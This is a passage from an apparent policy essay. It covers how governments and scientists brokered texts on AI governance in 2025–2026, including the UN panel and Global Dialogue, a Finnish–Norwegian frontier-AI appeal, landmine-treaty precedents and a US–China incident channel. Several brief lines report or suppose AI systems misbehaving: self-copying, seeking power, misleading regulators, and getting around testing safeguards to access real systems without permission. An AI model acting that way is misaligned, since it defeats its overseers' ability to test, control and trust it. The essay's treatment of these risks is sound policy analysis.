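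The co-facilitators tried several designs for the panel. Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes an expert committee of 20, appointed by the Secretary-General, alongside a second body of 40. The May draft replaced these with a single panel of 40, chosen by an appointment committee. Governments would elect ten of the committee's members and the Secretary-General would name the other ten, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). This divided the power equally between them, but the committee would have to be set up before the panel could be chosen.

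The second revision, of 4 June, dropped the appointment committee and instead had the Assembly appoint people from a list recommended by the Secretary-General. In the accompanying letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) said they had used governments' edits and their own "bridging proposals", and meant to move to a silence procedure soon. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted that the new text was less detailed than its predecessors. Deleting details can quickly reduce the number of disputes, but several details came back in later drafts.

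The table compares the last drafts available in full with the resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted.

| Question | Second revision, 4 June | Third revision, 24 June | Fourth revision, 17 July | Adopted, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' nominees for the panel | "Due consideration" | "Due consideration" | Not mentioned | "Due consideration" |
| Limit on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
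| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Military AI | Mentioned only in describing the Compact | Excluded from the resolution | Excluded from the resolution, panel and Dialogue | Excluded from all three |
| Open-source AI as a topic | Absent | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| What governments would do after the first Dialogues | Write a chapter of the Compact's review | Adopt a separate resolution | Negotiate a declaration | Hold consultations on "common understandings" |
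| AI safety as a topic | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" systems | Same | Same | Same |

The last row helps explain how the talks could succeed. The phrase on safety stayed the same through four versions because it only named a topic for discussion. The resolution takes no side on binding rules, mandatory testing or the likelihood of catastrophe. The brokers had to design two institutions, and they left the contested safety questions for those institutions to take up.

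They also narrowed what the panel would do. The zero draft's mandate, reproduced by the business federation ICC (2025), would have had the panel assess AI's "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts", identify biases in models, and produce "timely and adaptive outputs". The adopted version omits capabilities and model bias. It asks for an annual summary report, which must analyse existing research and be "non-prescriptive", with shorter briefs if needed. Losing the word "capabilities" may matter little, because a scientist can hardly judge a system's risks without looking at what it can do. The ban on recommendations matters more, because it keeps the panel from telling governments which rules to adopt.

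On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put the fourth revision under silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) identified the plan for a declaration as the revision's main change. Two smaller changes probably caused as much trouble. The draft no longer mentioned governments' nominees, and it dropped the limit on nationality, which would have allowed more than two Americans or Chinese on the panel.

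That text was replaced. The United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025) appears on a UN page beside a fifth revision dated 1 August, two weeks after the deadline. The drafts do not identify any objectors, but the changes suggest what objectors wanted. The fifth revision restored governments' nominees and the limit on nationality, which suited states that wanted more control over the panel. It also dropped the declaration, which suited anyone wary of a new negotiated text on AI, very likely including the United States. This looks like a trade, but the drafts cannot show whether the two concessions were linked.

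According to the UN General Assembly record, the Assembly's President then submitted the final draft in his own name. Supporting it therefore did not mean supporting a particular group of sponsors. The preamble cites both the Assembly's American-led resolution on AI of March 2024 and the Chinese-led one of July 2024, so neither country had to endorse a history that left out its own contribution.

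The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 26 August. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), the developing countries' bloc thanked the co-facilitators but warned that its "considerable flexibility" did not mean giving up its priorities. According to the UN, the European Union welcomed the consensus and said it had consistently put the panel's independence first. Both could claim success because the Secretary-General would propose the panel's members and the Assembly would appoint them.

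The United States did not stop the adoption, but six months later it asked for a vote on the panel's members and opposed them. The brokers had found a text that the United States would let pass, which is all consensus requires, but they had not won its support.

CSIS repeats the description of the result as a "minimum common denominator". Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, praise its detail, citing explicit mandates, timelines and outputs. Manger works on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, though she wrote in a personal capacity. Both descriptions are fair, because the text is precise about institutions but barely covers safety.

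CSIS's phrase leaves out the fact that the resolution does not require governments to approve the panel's reports. Governments used consensus to create the panel, which can then publish findings without their consensus. A state that would have blocked a sentence on severe risk in a declaration can't block it in a panel report. The state can still ignore the report, however, and the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at the review of the Compact.

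Confidential brokering also limited outside participation. Over eight months, campaigners, academics and companies got two invitations to speak, for a couple of hours each time, according to Rahimi-Midani. They sent papers instead. The Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a mandate for the panel and revised its proposal to fit the zero draft. In April a group of organisations sent both ambassadors the *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (Derechos Digitales, 2025), and by June Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) was warning that the process had gone off track. Privacy probably made it easier for governments to compromise, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell what those governments conceded.

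### What scientists could agree on

Scientists have also brokered agreement on AI safety by meeting without instructions from their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in England in October 2023, bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

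At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. They should not seek undue power, help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. And they should not be able to mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines. None of the AI summit or G20 texts contains a prohibition like these.

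Agreement was easier for the scientists than it would be for diplomats, because their signatures did not commit their countries to anything and researchers who doubt that AI is dangerous are unlikely to attend or be invited. The dialogues therefore show that people from different countries can agree when they already share a concern. They are much weaker evidence that the US and Chinese governments could agree because, as with a statement from a single camp, the participants already held similar views.

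Some of the scientists' wording seems to have reached governments. Two months after the Beijing meeting, the Seoul ministers' statement listed among its severe risks a model that copies itself "without explicit human approval or permission". The phrase is close enough to the scientists' to suggest that a drafter knew their text, although both groups could have taken it from the same research. The ministers described a risk, whereas the scientists had called for a ban.

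The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025) deals with less disputed questions. The Singaporean government brought together more than 100 contributors from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions and companies. They grouped the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. They also identified work that rivals have a selfish reason to share, much as competing aircraft makers share information about accidents. The text leaves out policy, so nobody had to say whether testing should be compulsory. The UN's brokers used the same method, except that the scientists in Singapore could list loss of control as a research topic without first settling how likely it is.

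The International AI Safety Report comes closest to an official scientific text on the contested questions. Governments asked for it at Bletchley, and Bengio chairs it. A government backs the report by nominating someone to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers make the final decisions. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The report can describe disagreements among experts. The first edition, in January 2025, recorded that some experts thought a loss of human control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. A declaration cannot include such a sentence, because its purpose is to state what all the signatories accept.

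Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the United Kingdom and the European Union, backed the second edition of the scientific report, published on 3 February 2026. The United States had taken part in the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine. Less than three weeks later, it signed the New Delhi declaration. China had done roughly the reverse in 2024, when it stayed out of the Seoul ministers' statement although it had nominated an expert for the report. So a scientific format does not reliably win over a reluctant power, even when no government has to approve the contents.

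The 2026 edition also had no visible influence on the New Delhi text. Scientists influenced official wording most in 2024, when the governments running the summits already wanted safety language and needed someone to supply it.

The UN panel gives scientists another channel. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, have briefed the General Assembly. Its first report helped to prepare the Global Dialogue of July 2026, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to the speed of AI development, the concentration of power and AI's ability to spread persuasive falsehoods. He warned that companies were deploying the technology faster than its own builders could keep up with. He did not need governments' approval for this language, which is firmer than any in their joint texts since Seoul.

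### Can middle powers bridge Washington and Beijing?

A middle power is a state with some diplomatic weight but without the means to dominate a negotiation. Supporters of middle-power brokerage argue that these states can talk to both Washington and Beijing, and have a strong interest in doing so because they will live with the consequences of AI systems they do not build. Max Tegmark, who helped organise the Singapore meeting, made this case for Singapore, which gets on well with both sides and does not expect to build the most powerful AI itself.

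Third parties have had modest success in brokering agreement between the United States and China. Singapore got American and Chinese researchers to agree on a research agenda. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and Switzerland later presided over the weapons conference there. Britain brought both governments to the Bletchley summit, and Spain and Costa Rica produced a text that neither blocked. In each case the third party supplied a place, a process or a draft, but there is little sign that it changed what either government was prepared to accept.

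Washington and Beijing have also reached agreement directly, without a mediator. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describe the outcomes of the official talks as modest. They consider the most significant advance to be the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. That agreement is more definite than most statements about AI from larger forums. Earlier that year, the General Assembly had adopted the American-led and Chinese-led resolutions without a vote, with neither country blocking the other's text.

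Camp and Bachman recommend that the United States work with Britain and Japan as a fallback if cooperation with China proves impossible. By Zartman and Touval's reasoning, being American allies would not disqualify the two countries as mediators if they could deliver American concessions, but Britain's experience in this field gives no reason to think it can.

Lack of leverage is therefore the most serious objection to relying on middle powers. A formulator needs two parties that both want a deal but cannot agree on the wording. The participants in Singapore probably met that condition on research priorities, but the United States has not met it on binding rules because it objects to the rules themselves. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious.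 A middle power can prepare by having a draft ready and knowing whom to call, which would help a lot in the first weeks of a crisis.

Brokers, including those in AI talks, also have their own interests. According to the United Nations, Spain's representative spoke for both co-facilitators at the meeting that appointed the panel, then offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting. That is a harmless reward for a year's work, but a broker with a stake in the substance is more worrying, as France's chairing of the EU talks shows. Appointing two co-facilitators from different groups of states is a sensible precaution, because each can object if the other tilts the draft. The UN has kept this arrangement for the Global Dialogue, whose first co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia. An interest can also be useful, since a government with nothing to gain would be unlikely to spend eight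 months editing other states' text.

The remaining objection is that brokers want agreement even if the text is weak. Hosts and chairs get the credit for a text and the blame if there is none, while the harm from weak wording falls on others later. India's search for signatories fits this description well. Spain and Costa Rica did better. They gave up the declaration and accepted a narrower mandate, but by June they had turned an invitation to disclose conflicts of interest into a requirement, which remained in August. They also kept the Secretary-General in charge of the list of candidates, although some governments wanted that power for themselves.

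## What is issued when consensus fails

When no text is acceptable to every party, governments can still let the chair summarize the meeting, issue a statement from those who agree, force a vote, move to another forum, or leave the main rivals to talk directly. Each option needs the consent of fewer governments than a common text does, but each also gives up something a common text would provide.

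| Course | Who must consent | What it can say | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's summary | The chair | Whatever the chair can defend as a fair account | The governments' names |
| Coalition statement | Each signatory, for itself | As much as the coalition agrees on | The states outside it, often the ones that matter most |
| Majority vote | More than half of those voting, sometimes two-thirds | Recommendations, or the text of a treaty | The goodwill of the outvoted |
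| Another forum | The states that choose to go | Binding rules for those that join | The states that stay behind |
| Direct talks | The two rivals | What concerns both of them | Everyone else's say, and often a public text |

A summary or a coalition statement does not by itself show that talks failed, because governments also use them when they never tried to agree on a common text.

### Summaries that governments do not approve

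A chair's summary can give a meeting an outcome when its participants fail to agree. The CCW's experts on autonomous weapons fell back on one in 2021, and the United States wanted South Africa's G20 summit to end with one in 2025. For the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a summary was planned from the start. Under the General Assembly resolution that founded the Dialogue, its two Co-Chairs choose the main topics and draft a summary of each annual session. The resolution did not call for governments to agree on a text in Geneva, so the summary was not a substitute for one.

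The July 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly resolution provided for both a summary and a declaration, so the summary was not a substitute for the declaration that the drafters dropped in August. They replaced the declaration with "common understandings", which the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue are to seek. That session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will therefore be the first real test of whether the Dialogue's members can agree on anything. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

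The first Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, heard from delegations of 163 countries. They released an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The two-month wait may explain the word "finally" in the headline of CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

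The Co-Chairs observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development but has wide-ranging social and economic implications, and its opportunities have to be weighed against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, connectivity, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation.
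- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

None of the four takes a position on binding rules, compulsory testing or catastrophic harm. They also do not mention disagreement, although governments disagreed in their own statements in Geneva. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares those statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law", while the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The scholars conclude that a human rights approach divides governments, yet the Co-Chairs listed human rights as an area of convergence.

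Both readings are defensible. The Co-Chairs wrote only that rights must be "considered", which few delegations would dispute in public. A bloc can also leave a subject out of its statement without opposing it, and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77. But someone who read only the four points would not learn that the largest group of countries had chosen to talk about other subjects.

No government could veto the summary, so López and Tammsaar were free to write something stronger. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes how campaigners had asked them for red lines against social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The ban on lethal AI probably fell outside the Dialogue's non-military mandate, but the others did not. None of these red lines appears among the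 four convergences.

The Co-Chairs' caution is understandable, because a summary has to report what members said. In the five-state example, a chair could write a text at 7 but could not honestly claim that State A had converged on it. State A would disown the claim, which would make the next chairs' job harder. Konstantinos Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, saw "polite consensus on the surface" in Geneva and thought the United States and China were reluctant to make collective commitments. If he is right, there was little definite agreement on safety to summarise.

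When governments fail to reach consensus, the chair can still describe the dispute, setting out what each side wants and why. The International AI Safety Report does this for scientists who disagree about loss of control. A chair's summary suits this purpose because no government has to endorse the other side's view. Describing the dispute would also give the next negotiators a more useful starting point than a short list of points that nobody contests.

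The Global Partnership on AI produced a similar document earlier in the year, when its council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 alongside the AI Impact Summit. The co-chairs, ministers from Singapore and South Korea, issued it as a "summary statement". GPAI (2026) is written in the name of everyone present. "Ministers and Heads of Delegation" commend the partnership's achievements and welcome its projects. No paragraph begins with "some members" or notes a reservation, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the document for an adopted declaration.

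The safety content is limited but specific. The council wants wider participation in a voluntary system for AI developers to report how they follow a code of conduct. It also wants more study of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, and more open-source tools for checking that AI is trustworthy.

This summary may have replaced a failed text, but the statement does not mention an attempt at one. GPAI had issued declarations from New Delhi and Belgrade in 2024, so a summary was a weaker form of outcome. However, its contents are so uncontroversial that a failed negotiation seems unlikely. On the same day in the same city, the head of the American delegation rejected global governance of AI, and the co-chairs may have decided that a negotiated text was not worth the trouble.

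### A call without Washington or Beijing

Governments that want to say more than a forum will allow can issue a statement without the other members. On 21 September 2026, at UN headquarters in New York, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal on the most capable AI models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. They include both the president and the prime minister of Finland, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, and the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa.

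*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a short text from the President of the Republic of Finland, starts from recent events in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and accessed real-world systems without permission. It says AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It then makes a demand of three audiences.

Companies should adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

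These demands are more definite than anything in the texts that both the United States and China have signed. Even the Bletchley Declaration, the strongest of those texts, did not ask for compulsory tests. The Call also takes a side on who should test frontier models by asking for outside evaluators to do some of the testing.

The Call's wording is still looser than it first appears. A company cannot meaningfully make testing mandatory for itself, and the Call does not specify who would impose the duty or punish a breach. The signatories ask UN members only to explore a new institution. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the Call does not specify the thresholds or create a testing regime. The signatories would have to negotiate these among themselves, and might disagree.

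A comparison with the G20 suggests how much the consensus rule had been holding back. Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the EU are all G20 members. Less than three weeks before the Call, the G20's ministers had agreed texts in Chapel Hill that barely touched on frontier safety. Those governments presumably knew about the subject already, but accepted what the American hosts would agree to and then made a stronger statement in the Call. This inference is uncertain because heads of AI companies had issued new warnings in between, and Støre said these had prompted the initiative, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but a consensus text is still poor evidence of what most of its members think.

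The Call's weakness is that the United States and China did not sign it, nor did Britain and France, which hosted two of the AI summits. By the UN panel's figures, the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers, so the 20 signatory countries together have at most about a tenth. They cannot test most frontier models before release unless the developers or the American and Chinese governments cooperate.

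Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The coalition lacks the backing from leading powers that the IAEA had. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped found the IAEA in 1957, despite their rivalry, because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. An AI agency without either leading power could write standards and train experts but would have very little to inspect.

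The Call remains open for endorsement, and the signatories may hope to gather support first and win over the larger powers later. António Guterres welcomed it the day it was launched and repeated its proposal for an institution nearly word for word, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). That kept the idea before all UN members, including those that had not signed.

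### Taking a blocked text to a vote

A large enough coalition can also outvote the objectors if it finds a body that allows votes. The clearest precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. A UN conference negotiated it under a consensus rule, and on the last day, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Mexico suggested adopting the treaty anyway, since the UN had no definition of consensus, but Russia objected. Supporters then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later with over 150 votes in favour and three against.

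Moving to a vote worked because the three objectors were not the most important arms exporters. The United States voted in favour, while Russia and China abstained, and China joined the treaty in 2020. The text was also already a compromise, because its supporters had spent years of consensus talks making it acceptable to large exporters. A vote late in a negotiation can save such a compromise from a few holdouts, but a majority that plans from the start to outvote a major power will probably write a stronger text and lose that country altogether.

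In 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to open talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty entered into force in 2021, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

The Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons have shown very broad support for new rules, but they could not bind the CCW, where one objection was enough to remove the word "negotiate" from the November 2026 mandate. The majority could still open treaty talks in New York. It would then have to decide whether it preferred a treaty without the United States and Russia to two more years of talks with them in Geneva.

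An Assembly vote would achieve less on frontier AI, because a resolution can only recommend and the two leading powers would be free to ignore it. But the Assembly could still, for example, create a body or ask the UN's scientific panel for a report, and neither power could prevent it. The Assembly appointed the panel's members by vote over an American objection.

### How the landmine and cluster munitions treaties left the CCW

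The majority in the CCW has walked out before. In May 1996, its parties finished revising the convention's landmine rules, which still let armies use mines against people if the mines were detectable and either deactivated themselves or lay inside marked and guarded areas. Governments and campaigners who wanted a ban had failed to get one under the consensus rule.

That October, Canada invited about 50 sympathetic states to Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by asking them to come back within about a year to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. Austria wrote the first draft, and the final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997.

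The organisers had changed two rules. They admitted as full participants only states that had endorsed the aim of a ban, so the least willing members were not there to weaken the treaty. They also allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. When the others refused, it withdrew its proposals and stayed out of the treaty, which 122 states signed in Ottawa that December.

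The same thing happened ten years later with cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode at first but kill people long afterwards. The CCW's review conference of November 2006 would not start negotiations on a ban. Norway announced its own process, 46 states committed to it in Oslo the following February, and 107 adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. To keep the support of American allies, the drafters let members fight alongside countries that still used the weapons.

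The United States, China and Russia have joined neither treaty, but both have achieved a good deal. Members have destroyed more than 55 million landmines and, by the end of 2023, all the cluster munitions they had declared. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. The treaties also affected non-members. The United States has hardly laid any mines since 1991, and its last maker of cluster munitions stopped producing them in 2016, partly because of political pressure.

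Some of these gains have been lost. Casualties have risen again with the wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine, and Russia has used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the landmine treaty. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, eight months before Stubb launched his appeal on AI. The Finnish government had concluded that it was no longer safe to give up landmines while Russia kept them.

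Leaving a forum to negotiate elsewhere also affects what states can later agree on inside it. In 2011 the CCW considered a protocol on cluster munitions that was weaker than the 2008 treaty and would have banned only those made before 1980. The United States, Russia and China, which held much of the world's stock, could have accepted it. About 50 states, most of them members of the 2008 treaty, refused because they feared it would legitimize the newer weapons. Consensus let them protect the stricter rules they had already made, as it can when an agreement exists before the talks begin. However, the largest holders remained free of any specific limit.

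### Whether the precedent fits AI

The landmine treaty worked without the largest powers mainly because a country that joined got much of the benefit from its own actions. If it cleared its minefields and laid no more, its farmers were safer, even if the United States kept its stockpile. By contrast, a country can test every frontier AI model built on its territory and still suffer from one built elsewhere, because software crosses borders easily and the most serious risks are not local. A treaty among countries that build few frontier models would therefore protect its members much less.

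Autonomous weapons lie between the two. Like landmines, they have an organised campaign against them and a large majority of governments in favour of rules, and a treaty could make even countries outside it embarrassed to use them. But landmines were an old and cheap weapon that many generals thought they could do without. Armies expect autonomy to decide future wars, so they are much less likely to give it up out of embarrassment. Verification is also harder because a drone's software can change overnight, whereas inspectors could count mines as soldiers blew them up.

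Finland's withdrawal adds to these doubts. When a government gives up a weapon that a hostile neighbour keeps, it has to trust that it will not need the weapon. The five countries that left the landmine treaty lost that trust, and would probably lose it sooner over autonomous drones.

Supporters of a separate treaty reasonably point out that the landmine and cluster munitions treaties changed the behaviour of governments that never signed. No treaty with the major powers was on offer in 1997, so it is unfair to compare the landmine treaty with an ideal one that they all joined. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners have long urged governments to follow the same route on autonomous weapons. A coalition on frontier models would also have leverage that the landmine campaign lacked, because AI companies want customers in Europe, Canada and Australia, and those governments could make independent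 testing a condition of selling there. The companies might keep their best models off those markets, but that would cost them money.

The precedent seems most useful for a limited treaty on the most unpredictable weapons and those that target people, which is close to what the Red Cross has proposed. It is much less useful to governments worried about losing control of frontier models, because they need the countries where the models are built to join.

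### Washington and Beijing on their own

The United States and China, the two governments that stayed out of the Finnish–Norwegian appeal, reached their own agreement four days later. It had been in preparation since the spring. After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman confirmed that they had agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had said that one purpose was to keep the models away from "non-state actors". Chinese and American officials then discussed AI during trade talks just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) used the standard diplomatic terms "candid" and "constructive" to describe the exchanges.

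At the end of the visit, on 25 September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their accounts agree on both measures and on holding the next round in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

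The two governments' accounts use different names for the technology. According to InfoCom, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese foreign ministry kept writing about artificial intelligence and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, a diplomatic way to accept the US's use of the term without adopting it. Because the governments published separate accounts, they could leave the difference unresolved, whereas a forum drafting a joint text would have had to settle on a term or put it in brackets.

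The disagreement over the name is probably harmless, because both sides know which technology they mean. The gaps in the incident channel matter more. The White House gave no start date, and InfoCom notes that it is unclear what kinds of incident the channel would cover or what information each side would share.

Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and said an incident involving nuclear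 command should reach both leaders quickly.

Triolo also identified the main practical difficulty, which is that a government cannot warn a rival about an incident it has not heard of. Each country would first need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents to its government. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Each also has a reason to withhold reports, because they may reveal how capable its models are.

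Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support. The dialogue seems similarly limited. The specialists did not expect it to cover technological cooperation or general rules for AI, and the other 191 UN members have no say in it. It was also part of a package that included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, so a trade dispute could end the AI talks. The trade truce had been extended by only two months beyond 10 November.

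Washington and Beijing will not sign the same demanding text, but they were willing to set up a way to warn each other. The Finnish–Norwegian appeal had called for shared incident reports the same week, so this may be the safety measure on which the coalition and the two rivals are closest. But the coalition wants reports that many governments can use, and Washington and Beijing would probably keep theirs secret.

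Public reports do not establish whether the November round took place. The leaders had planned to attend each other's summits, APEC in Shenzhen that month and the G20 in Miami in December, so their officials had convenient occasions to meet.

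## Whether joint statements change what states and companies do

A declaration is not binding, so it can only change behaviour indirectly. Defenders of non-binding texts claim four such effects, and each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

| What a text might do | What would show it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Fix shared terms | Later laws and company policies use the words with the same meaning | Everyone uses the words but defines them differently |
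| Create bodies | A new body does useful work that no government had planned before the meeting | A host announces something it had already decided to pay for |
| Give officials a mandate | Officials win money, staff or a law by pointing to the text | A government does what it already wanted to do |
| Expose broken promises | Critics name the offenders, and some of them change course | Critics name the offenders, and nothing happens |

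Governments usually sign joint statements that match what they already intend to do, so it is hard to show that a statement caused a later change.

### How the Toronto groups score promises

Two research groups at the University of Toronto check whether G7 and G20 members keep their summit promises. The G7 group has published a report every year since 1996. The latest, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), covers 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. Analysts search public sources for what each member did over the following year. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. They then average the scores and convert the result to a scale from 0% to 100%, so a promise that every member had only begun to carry out would score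 50%.

Compliance with the 20 commitments averaged 80%, compared with 90% to 96% for the four previous summits. Compliance is a little lower in the G20, whose members averaged 70% on 13 commitments from 2024, according to the G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, and about 71% over all its summits.

Promises about AI tend to score higher. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, puts the G7's average at 92% for AI promises, based on only four assessments, and 78% for all subjects. *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 summit, gives an average of 74% for the wider group of digital commitments, based on 22 assessments. The table shows some of the AI promises the groups have scored. The 2023 result is from the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024), and the 2024 result from the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit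 Final Compliance Report* (2025).

| Promise | Forum and year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Promote retraining for people at risk of being left out | G7, 2018 | 75% |
| "Continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" | G7, 2019 | 100% |
| "Aim to rally all partners" around a human-centred approach | G7, 2021 | 94% |
| "Promote international cooperation" on AI | G20, 2023 | 95% |
| Work to ensure that AI supports equal opportunities at work | G7, 2024 | 94% |
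| Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | G7, 2025 | 88% |
| Adopt AI to help build energy systems | G7, 2025 | 88% |

Kirton concludes that "what G7 leaders promise together at their summits, their governments then do back home", but the scores don't show that the promises caused the actions. A member earns +1 for acting in line with a promise, whatever its reason, and G7 governments would probably have wanted small firms to use AI even without a summit.

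The table supports the other objection, that easy promises score well. 18 of the 20 G20 members, including the United States, China and Russia, got full marks for promoting international cooperation, which a government can do by attending a few meetings. In the 2025 report, the lowest score, 31%, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with minimum criteria for the market, and no member complied fully. That promise was unusually specific, because the roadmap would either exist or not, but it is only one example.

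The Toronto researchers have long known about this problem. *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (Juricevic 2000) reproduces a coding manual with a separate five-point scale for ambition. One test was whether a promise changed the status quo or maintained it, and the manual gave "We will continue to…" as an example of maintaining it. The G7's AI promise of 2019 opens with those words, and it scored 100% for compliance. The 2026 report publishes compliance scores without ambition scores, so readers have to judge each promise's ambition from its wording.

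None of the promises in the table required a government to restrain a dangerous AI system. G7 leaders' AI commitments also focus less on risk than they once did. By Kirton's count, 21 of their 24 commitments in 2018 dealt with risks, compared with eight of 47 in their 2025 statement on AI. The studies show that members seldom act directly against what they have signed, but they don't show how governments would respond to a demanding safety promise, because the G7 and G20 have made so few.

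### What Bletchley created

The government institutes that test AI models and the International AI Safety Report are usually cited as evidence that the Bletchley summit of November 2023 mattered, but the British government had planned both before the delegates arrived. It announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced models in April 2023. On 26 October, a week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, and said he would propose an international panel to report on the state of AI science. The United States announced its own institute on the day the Bletchley Declaration came out, so the declaration can't have been the reason for it.

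The declaration's signatories promised to support a network of scientific research on AI safety, but the declaration did not establish either institution. The plan for the report appeared in a separate chair's statement the next day. Several companies also agreed at the summit to let the British institute test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

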